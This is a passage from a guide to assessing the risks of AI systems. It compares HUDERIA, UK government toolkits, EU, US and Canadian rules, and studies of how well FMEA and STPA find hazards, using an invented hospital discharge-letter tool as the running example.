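- In the stakeholder engagement process, the team works out who could be affected, what its own members are likely to overlook, and how to involve the people it has missed.
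- In the risk and impact assessment, the team examines how each impact could occur and rates it.
- In the mitigation plan, the team decides what to change and, where appropriate, how people who are harmed can get a remedy. It then reviews the results as the system and its surroundings change.

The initial analysis includes "zero questions" about whether to use AI at all. One is whether existing processes would solve the problem better, given the risk that AI adds. The team can end the assessment at this stage if it finds that the system is incompatible with human rights or that significant impacts are unlikely. A spelling checker, for example, would not need the full procedure.

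Severity has three components: scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), and reversibility (how far those people can be restored to their earlier situation). Assessors consider each component, and probability separately, for each impact and each affected group. This is more informative than a single severity score, because a brief mistake that affects thousands of people needs a different response from a permanent injury to one person.

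Scope also includes exposure, the proportion of a group's members who are harmed. Recording it for each group would show whether the omission rate is much higher among the patients with the most medicines, even when the overall rate is low.

The Council of Europe gives no formula for combining the four variables and leaves the method to national authorities and project teams. Consultation is also optional, though the guidance on it is more detailed than in the other frameworks. Teams reflect on how their own background limits what they notice, and pay particular attention to people who have little influence over the system. The Council had not yet produced the detailed questions for this element when it published the guidance in April 2026. The published resources include lists of risk factors and areas of concern, which help a team think of harms. The Council describes risk factors as conditions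 associated with harm, not necessarily causes of it, so the team still has to work out the causes.

### Two British toolkits

The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September, is for people in government who design, buy or run AI products. It follows the Orange Book, the government's general guidance on risk. Teams identify risks, score them, choose a treatment and keep monitoring. They work through questions in nine categories:

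- finance
- legal compliance
- transparency
- fairness
- accountability
- redress
- technical robustness
- security
- people and the environment

The team should include senior leaders, data and security staff, lawyers, subject experts and end users. Ideally, an AI governance officer leads it. The toolkit's definition of end users includes people outside government who use an AI product, but a patient who only receives a letter a doctor produced with AI fits it poorly. A hospital following the toolkit should therefore add patients to the list.

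The team records each risk, its owner and its treatment in a workbook or an existing risk register. It scores impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. The likelihood bands make the usual problems with such scores worse:

| Likelihood score | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 5% |
| 2 | 5% to 20% |
| 3 | 20% to 50% |
| 4 | 50% to 80% |
| 5 | Above 80% |

A catastrophe gets a 1 for likelihood whether its chance is 4% or one in a million. Either way, it scores 5 out of 25, the same as a negligible nuisance that is almost certain. Like the NHS matrix, the guidance doesn't specify a period or a number of cases, so the hospital should again write the frequency next to the score. Departments can weight the scores and compare them with the level of risk their board has agreed to accept, but neither step distinguishes a 4% chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

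The four treatments are to avoid a risk, limit it, transfer it or accept it. The UK Government also recommends planning what to do if the risk occurs, an option it says is often overlooked. Such a plan could have shortened the nine or ten days that Anthropic took to warn the Philadelphia police.

*The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) deals with the harm that well-meaning staff can cause by using a tool in ordinary ways. Government Communications developed the toolkit while introducing Assist, a writing tool for civil servants that more than 200 public organisations have used. It describes an invented employee, Marco, who becomes tired and less productive after his organisation automates all his easy tasks, because he needed them as a rest. Something similar could happen to doctors who stop writing simple letters and spend the time on difficult patients instead.

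The toolkit has six categories of risk:

- poor checking of outputs
- use of the tool for unsuitable tasks
- staff and public reactions
- changes to workflow
- ethics
- overreliance on technology

A mixed group uses the questions in each category to run a "pre-mortem", in which people imagine that the project has gone wrong and ask how. This is closer to a hazard-finding technique than anything in the other frameworks. Unlike STPA, it doesn't make a team go through every decision in turn, but it is quick and needs no specialist training.

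The Assist team listed more than 100 possible risks and used workshops to reduce them to 33 priorities, based on expected likelihood and severity. Each member was responsible for one category, and the team met every fortnight for 45 minutes to review the risks. The team also studied anonymised samples of what people typed into the tool, which are better evidence of use than its own guesses, and found that many people used it to summarise documents. Government Communications reports demoting some risks that didn't materialise and adding new ones, but doesn't say how many.

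The toolkit is particularly good on human review. Reviewers need relevant expertise, enough time, and the authority to challenge the output. A hospital that writes "a doctor checks every draft" in its workbook should have to show that the doctor has all three. The review would be hard to defend if the doctor had only four minutes for it at the end of a shift and may never have met the patient.

### The law in December 2026

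The main risk duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 9, the provider, usually the developer, must manage risk throughout the system's life. It must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and take account of what the deployer can be expected to know.

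Article 27 of the EU AI Act separately requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those people, the human oversight, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify the market surveillance authority. The article doesn't require them to consult the people affected.

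Neither duty applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to two later dates (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

| Duty | Who owes it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9), for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
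| Risk management (Article 9), for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | Provider | 2 August 2028 |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment (Article 27), for most Annex III uses | The deployers described above | 2 December 2027 |

If the hospital were in the EU, it might never have to do an Article 27 assessment for the discharge tool, because Annex III includes emergency triage and decisions about who is eligible for public healthcare, but not drafting letters. If the tool counted as a medical device that an outside body has to certify, the supplier would have to meet Article 9 from August 2028. The supplier would have to consider how hospitals typically use the tool, but it could hardly know about one practice's clerk. EU data-protection law would probably already require the hospital to do a separate assessment, since the tool processes health records on a large scale.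 That assessment would be the natural place to describe what happens to the letters.

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) covers federal agencies' use of AI. AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, complete an impact assessment, monitor the results, train operators, provide human oversight and a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. They had a year to comply, after which they must stop using a system that falls short unless a senior official grants a waiver. A Veterans Affairs hospital, unlike a private one, would have to consider whether the discharge tool qualifies as high-impact.

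Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments that use automated systems to make or support administrative decisions. Before a system goes live, the department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire of roughly 100 questions about risks and safeguards. The score places the system at one of four levels, based partly on how lasting and reversible its effects are. Higher levels bring stricter duties, and at the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments must publish the results.

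A weakness of the scoring is that it can lower a system's risk level without evidence that its safeguards work. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards can deduct 15% from its risk score, but those points come from answers about planned safeguards. A system that scores 55% of the maximum for risk would be at level III, but the deduction brings it to about 47%, which is level II. The department could then let the system make the final decision.

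Both governments revise these rules fairly often. The American memorandum replaced one from March 2024, and Canada amended its directive in June 2025. An agency should check the current text before it starts an assessment.

### Choosing a framework and keeping one record

A hospital should start with what the law or its contracts require, then choose a framework to cover what those requirements leave out. HUDERIA suits systems that could seriously affect people's rights, because of how it treats severity. ISO/IEC 42005 suits an organisation that already uses ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's chapters are free and are strongest on choosing measures. The UK's risk toolkit suits departments that already report risks in the Orange Book's format, and the hidden-risks toolkit is a good supplement to any of the others.

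Suppose the hospital wants to use both HUDERIA and the UK's AI Risk Management Toolkit. Most of its existing records would serve for both.

| The hospital's record | Use in HUDERIA | Use in the UK toolkit | Is one record enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the tool in use | Initial scoping | Background for the risk questions | Yes, if it names who is responsible for what |
| Standard for good output | Whether the tool will meet the hospital's needs | Technical robustness | Yes |
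| List of harms | Impacts on rights, for each affected group | Risks in nine categories | Partly, since the toolkit also covers costs to the hospital |
| FMEA tables, fault trees and STPA diagrams | How each impact could occur | Reasons for the scores | Yes |
| Ratings | Scale, scope, reversibility and probability | Impact multiplied by likelihood | No |
| Test results | Evidence of probability, and later reviews | Evidence of likelihood, and monitoring | Yes |
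| Planned changes | Mitigation and remedies | Avoid, limit, transfer or accept | Partly |

HUDERIA and the UK workbook differ most in how they rate risks. For the violent partner who opens a letter, a HUDERIA record might read: "Scale: severe. Scope: one patient, perhaps also children. Reversibility: none. Probability: unknown." The UK workbook requires a number for likelihood. If someone enters 1 because the event sounds rare, the risk scores 5 out of 25. A late letter that only annoys people might score 2 × 4 = 8 and rank higher.

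The hospital should keep the HUDERIA entry as its main record, because it can derive a UK score from the entry but can't reconstruct the entry from the score. It should also write "likelihood unknown" beside the score.

The hospital could transfer a risk by having the supplier agree to pay for any injuries. That would deal with the hospital's financial risk, but the patient would be just as likely to bleed. Under HUDERIA, the team would still have to consider how to prevent the injury and what remedy the patient would have.

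### The charge that frameworks produce paperwork

Critics say, with some justification, that organisations can complete such frameworks without making anyone safer. A hospital could answer every question in the UK toolkit with "a doctor reviews each draft", score the likelihood as 1, accept the risk and file the workbook. It could follow HUDERIA and skip the consultation. It could write something under every heading in the ISO template while the medicine list remained a day out of date. Filling in forms also takes time that a pharmacist could spend reading drafts, and a completed form may reassure managers who would otherwise have asked questions.

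Without the form, though, there might be no record at all. At Kenwood High School, for example, without attendance records, investigators couldn't confirm that principals had been trained. Others can also check the claims in a written assessment. If the hospital has recorded that doctors correct 80% of omissions, and a test shows that they correct 40%, someone has to explain the difference. If the hospital has recorded its decision not to measure whether patients understand their letters, it can't later say that nobody had thought of it.

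This reply is strongest where the record has consequences. American agencies must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum practices, Canadian departments must publish their results, and Article 27 will require deployers to notify an authority. A voluntary framework creates no such duties unless a contract or a board adds them. Separate evidence is needed to show how often organisations complete their assessments properly or act on them, because the form doesn't show this.

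On balance, the hospital should use a framework, but it should use the form to record its findings. It can limit the paperwork by linking each entry to a decision, an owner and a date. For example, the entry on omissions might read: "If doctors correct fewer than 70% of omissions in the next seeded test, the medical director suspends the tool on that ward." The hospital can leave out an entry if no law requires it and nobody can name a decision it would change.

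## Judge whether an assessment can be relied on

A manager, auditor or regulator who receives a finished assessment usually has no time to repeat the work. They can use five tests to judge whether to rely on it, and an auditor could apply a quick version of each within a few days.

| Test | Question | Quick version |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the list include harms that later occurred in similar systems? | Collect 20 incidents the assessors haven't seen and look for each one on the list |
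| Repeatability | Would a second team find the same harms? | Ask two people to list the ten worst harms without reading the assessment |
| Traceability | Does each serious harm lead to a requirement, a test and a named owner? | Follow the three worst harms all the way through and phone the owners |
| Independence | Could the assessor stop or delay the release? | Ask for the written rule and for an occasion when someone used it |
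| Effect | What changed because of the assessment? | Compare the system before and after |

The best measurements of coverage and repeatability below come from hospital care and defence equipment. They show how well teams find hazards in general, but hazards in AI systems may be harder to find, partly because suppliers keep changing the systems.

### Coverage

Even careful teams can miss much of what goes wrong. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), two teams of hospital staff in one English NHS trust carried out an FMEA of how their hospitals used two antibiotics. The researchers then compared the results with the trust's incident reports. The teams had listed the type of failure involved in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents (59%). Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed.

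The reports ran from January 2006 to January 2009. The teams began work in 2009, so they could have found the omitted doses by reading their own trust's database.

Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, made a similar comparison for lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre. The team had listed 36 failure modes, which accounted for 25 of the 38 incidents that staff reported over two years. The 13 incidents it had missed included six delays, three problems with appointment times, and two omitted scans.

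In both studies, many of the missed incidents involved something that happened late or not at all. An auditor reviewing the discharge tool's assessment could therefore start by checking whether it covers letters that are never sent and letters that arrive after the weekend.

Vague entries can make coverage look better than it is. An entry such as "communication failure" would match almost any incident involving a letter. An auditor should count a match only if the entry could have led someone to a safeguard against that incident.

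These studies suggest that a first assessment may cover only about two-thirds of later incidents, though the numbers are small and staff don't report everything. It's normal to miss some failure modes, so it matters more whether anyone adds them later. Gilmore and Rowbottom's centre added four after reading the incident reports. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a reporting system linked to an FMEA, which helped analysts find 16 more failure modes in a little over 15 months.

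Ratings are also worth comparing with incident reports. The teams in Shebl and colleagues' study expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams also rated the harm as more serious, which may be because they imagined the worst effects, whereas the staff had seen what happened. But under-reporting could explain some of the gap in frequency, so the gap doesn't prove that the teams were wrong.

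There is less evidence about which method identifies the most risks. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared four methods with a benchmark analysis of an invented workplace. STPA had the highest hit rate, but a different analyst applied each method, so its result may reflect the analyst's skill rather than the method. The benchmark was itself an analysis, not a record of real accidents.

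### Repeatability

A repeatable method gives different analysts the same results for the same system. The two antibiotic teams each listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Their scores also differed so much that the teams would have fixed different problems first.

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports a better result from Britain's Ministry of Defence. Two contractors competing for the same equipment contract each kept a hazard list, working from the same requirements and safety standard. Independent safety auditors matched the lists against each other halfway through and again at the end.

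| | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on contractor 1's list | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards on contractor 2's list | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found in total | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total, including those nobody found | 67.5 | 46.9 |

The estimate in the last row uses a method that biologists developed for counting animals. They catch some, tag them and release them, then see how many of the next catch have tags. For hazards, the formula is

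N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers on the two lists and N₁₂ is the number on both. At the end, this gives 40 × 41 / 35 = 46.9, so the contractors had probably missed about one hazard between them. For the antibiotic teams, it gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147. They had found 83 different failures, which would leave about 64 that neither team had thought of.

The formula assumes that the two teams work independently and that no hazard is easier to find than another. If both teams find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. Two teams of ward doctors might agree perfectly about the discharge tool yet both leave out the clerk who updates prescriptions. The second team should therefore include people with different jobs.

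Matching the lists also takes judgement. One contractor wrote "human error" where the other listed stress, poor training and inadequate manuals. Different auditors did the two comparisons, so some of the improvement may come from differences in how they matched entries.

Assessors can agree on a hazard but disagree on its severity. The contractors gave 23 of the 35 shared hazards the same severity, but for two others, one contractor wrote "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Some ratings differed because one design used more toxic materials. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* found that two cancer centres shared only six of their top 20 failure modes, even though they used the same equipment and procedures. The paper attributes this mainly to differences in how each centre worked. An auditor who finds a disagreement should ask for the reason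 before calling it an error.

STPA results depend on who draws the control diagram. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests that fixed steps for drawing the diagram and a minimum set of questions would make the method more repeatable, but didn't test this with several analysts.

A second team may be most useful for adding risks to the first team's list. Dallat, Salmon and Goode, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that their method had high validity when they pooled the participants' analyses. If a hospital can afford either two small teams or one large one, this is a reason to choose two and combine their lists.

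### What organisations do with risks they know about

An assessment can list the right harms and still protect nobody. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that before many disasters, people inside the organisation knew about the danger but nobody acted on it. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's performance. The title echoes Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*.)

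One of their cases is Silicon Valley Bank, which held many bonds. Bonds lose value when interest rates rise, and the bank's risk department ran a stress test with its own models and found that a rise would hurt the bank. The department then changed a core assumption in the model about how income from deposits responds to interest rates. About two and a half years later, rates had risen and the bank had to sell bonds at a loss. The news set off a run by depositors, and the bank collapsed. Kroll and colleagues blame incentives for short-term profit and a culture that rejected information threatening growth.

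The assessment had worked, but the bank changed the model instead of reducing the risk. The hospital in our example, whose figures are invented, could do the same. Suppose a seeded test shows that doctors catch only 40% of omissions, which leaves 15 a month after the pharmacist's check instead of 5. If someone then raised the pharmacist's assumed catch rate from 50% to 83%, the estimate would fall back to 5, but the letters would be no safer. An auditor should therefore ask for earlier drafts, find every rating that fell, and ask what evidence justified each change.

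Kroll and colleagues see a parallel in AI companies that sideline research on harms, send findings through lawyers and publicists, or treat a risk to people as a risk to the company's reputation. They cite former Meta employee Frances Haugen's testimony that the company ignored internal findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls' mental health.

They also describe requirements that nobody can trace. Software tools automatically keep a full history of code changes, but developers are haphazard about recording why they changed a requirement, if they record it at all. If the hospital's supplier removed a warning last spring, the code history would show who removed it and when, but perhaps not whether anyone had considered the patients it protected.

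A risk can also end up as no group's responsibility. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues use the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. The hospital doctor with four minutes per letter is in much the same position. The supplier can say that doctors must check every draft, and the hospital can say that it told them to, but neither has to give them more time.

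Kroll and colleagues studied only cases that ended in disaster, leaving out organisations that behaved just as badly without a disaster following. Their cases are persuasive about how an organisation can ignore a known danger, but they don't show how often doing so leads to disaster.

### Traceability

To test traceability, an auditor can take one of the worst harms and ask which requirement is meant to prevent it, which test shows that the requirement works, and who is responsible. If the harm is that a violent partner opens a patient's letter, the requirement might be that staff ask every patient where to send letters. The test might be to check 50 records for the patient's answer, and the owner might be a ward manager named in the file. The auditor should then phone the ward manager to check that they are still in the job and know about the requirement.

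It also helps to work backwards from safeguards to harms. If the tool blocks a signature when two medicine lists differ, someone should be able to name the harm this prevents. Otherwise, a later manager may remove the block as a nuisance.

*Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes an audit of an STPA project that wasn't producing the expected results. The auditors used an evaluation worksheet from the industry standard SAE J3307. They reviewed the control diagrams, hazards, unsafe actions and scenarios, and checked whether the resulting safety constraints were traceable. They also interviewed the programme office, the team doing the analysis and neighbouring teams. The audit found clear gaps and their causes, and was meant to help managers decide whether to continue, change direction or pause. However, it happened only because of luck and an influential supporter inside the organisation.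 Anyone commissioning an assessment should schedule an audit from the start.

As with the formal frameworks, a complete set of documents can still be worthless, and Kroll and colleagues warn that a large amount of irrelevant documentation can be worse than none. A requirement that "staff should take care" is easy to trace but doesn't prevent any harm, so the auditor should read at least one test result in full.

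### Independence

An assessor who can only advise may be right and still be overruled. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that launching in such cold weather raised the risk of failure, but because of pressure at both NASA and its contractor, their warnings didn't stop the launch. Kroll and colleagues conclude that an organisation must not only let people object but also agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive.

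They also doubt the value of appointing an official critic. In experiments, a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent wasn't authentic or when others saw it as a formality. A critic also needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

At large internet companies, reliability engineers and managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have. If the service exceeds that limit, new features wait. Managers can often override the rule, but they have to accept a written review of what happened. The hospital could similarly let its chief executive override a stop on the discharge tool, provided that the chief executive signs a public explanation. Having to sign would make chief executives less willing to override a stop.

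Independence also matters before an assessment begins. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) describes a Finnish children's hospital department where staff proposed 19 topics for an FMEA. The person in charge of each unit or process decided whether to go ahead. Teams completed only eight. Of the other 11, seven failed for lack of time, three because the person in charge thought the analysis unnecessary, and one because the unit found no suitable process. Those three decisions may have been right, but the person who would have to fix any problems shouldn't be the only one who decides whether to look for them.

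Case histories like Challenger explain why an assessor needs the authority to stop a release, but they can't show how much harm that authority prevents. Measuring that would require comparing organisations where assessors had this authority with similar ones where they didn't.

### Effect

The Finnish teams found 59 failure modes and planned 52 corrective actions, some as simple as telling colleagues about a new procedure. Färlin-Helin and colleagues don't report whether anyone carried them out. They say FMEA studies usually recommend improvements but rarely report fewer failures afterwards.

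Researchers have the same problem with AI. After interviewing practitioners about FMEA and STPA, Rismani and colleagues called for research on whether such frameworks work. Kroll and colleagues say there is little research on whether the many competing ways of documenting AI systems improve communication about risk enough to make the systems safer. They add that studies of risk reduction are inherently limited, because a year without accidents doesn't prove that a system was safe.

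An auditor can still check the effect in stages, asking first whether the planned change happened, then whether the hazard became rarer, and finally whether fewer people came to harm. For the discharge tool, the auditor can check the first by inspecting the software and the second by counting omissions in signed letters each month. The third may take years to check, since serious bleeds are rare.

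Sometimes an assessment changes nothing because the design was already good. The assessors should then be able to name a result that would have led them to recommend a change. If they can't, the hospital had probably decided to release the tool before the assessment began.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

An assessment could pass all five tests and still leave out what matters most to the people affected, because organisations tend to define impacts in terms they can measure. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises research arguing that these impacts are only proxies for the harm people experience.

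For example, the hospital might measure harm by how many patients return within 30 days. An 82-year-old who can't understand the letter might be frightened into stopping all their tablets for two weeks, and their daughter might take unpaid leave to sort out the medicines. Neither harm would appear in the figures unless the patient returned to hospital. The coverage test might not reveal the problem either, because hospital staff also decide what to report as an incident.

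The same question arises with pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. Kroll and colleagues say that most are far less accurate on darker skin, but that earlier studies had judged the error acceptable. The US regulator didn't issue a formal alert until 2021. Researchers had measured the error, but that didn't settle whether it was acceptable, or for which patients.

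One reply is that measurable terms make an assessment checkable, which is why Murphy and Matthews prefer observable factors to judgement. A hospital could more easily deny that its letters cause "loss of dignity" than dispute a count of patients who took the wrong tablets. This is a good reason to keep the measures, but it doesn't show that they cover everything.

Another reply is to give someone outside the organisation power over the assessment. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) discusses proposals for developers to report expected impacts to a government agency. The paper argues that this could help courts recognise harms and could bring the public into a relationship with both industry and government, which audits alone don't do. The research summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report* adds that the outside body must be able to compel changes. But an agency could also define harm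 too narrowly, especially if it relies on the developer's figures.

Affected people can also help write the definitions, if they join early enough. Kroll and colleagues cite a study of the American AI industry that found consultation usually starts late, mostly gathers commercially useful concerns and rarely includes affected people who don't use the product. They contrast this with ORES, a Wikipedia project in which community members could raise problems, test early models, adjust settings and relabel the training data. The members' work resolved many biases and errors because they could change the system as well as comment on it.

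Proxy measures do leave things out, as critics say, but dropping them would make assessments harder to check. The hospital could record each harm in a patient's own words, put the measure beside it, and note what the measure would miss. An auditor should ask whether any patient added a harm to the list, and whether the hospital later deleted it.

### Two extracts from a discharge-summary assessment

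Both extracts are invented and concern the same risk. The first is weak:

> **Risk 14: Inaccurate output.** The tool may occasionally omit clinical information. Likelihood 2, impact 3, score 6 (low). Mitigation: a doctor reviews every draft. Residual risk accepted. Owner: Digital Team.

The second is sound:

> **Harm 14: A patient restarts a blood thinner that the hospital had stopped, and bleeds.** The draft letter omits the change and the doctor signs it. One patient said, "I took them because nobody told me not to." The evidence for this harm is a patient interview and two complaints about letters written without AI. A second team, which included a family doctor, also listed it. The worst plausible result is death, and the frequency of injury is unknown. The system must block signing if the draft and the live pharmacy record differ. The test for this uses 3,000 past hospital stays and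 is repeated after every update. Maria Lindqvist, the chief pharmacist, is responsible for this risk and can suspend the tool, as she did for six days in March. The hospital added the block that month, and omissions in signed letters fell from 11 in February to 1 in April. This entry does not cover patients who already have tablets at home (see Harm 15).

| Test | Weak extract | Sound extract |
|---|---|---|
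| Coverage | Would match almost any incident, so a match means little | Describes a specific event and draws on past complaints |
| Repeatability | Two teams could agree on the words and mean different harms | A second team with a different background found the same harm |
| Traceability | No testable requirement, no test and no named person | Leads from the harm to a requirement, a test and an owner |
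| Independence | The team introducing the tool may have accepted the risk itself | The owner can suspend the tool and has done so |
| Effect | Nothing changed | The hospital added a safeguard, and a count shows fewer omissions |

An auditor could check every claim in the sound extract by looking at the software, repeating the count or phoning Lindqvist. The extract still doesn't prove that the tool is safe. The test depends on the pharmacy record, which may be wrong, and a fall from 11 omissions to 1 doesn't show how many bleeds the block prevented.

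The tool described in the weak extract might be just as safe, but nobody could tell from the entry. The auditor should return the entry and ask which information the tool omits, how this affects the patient, how many omissions doctors catch, and who in the Digital Team would answer calls.
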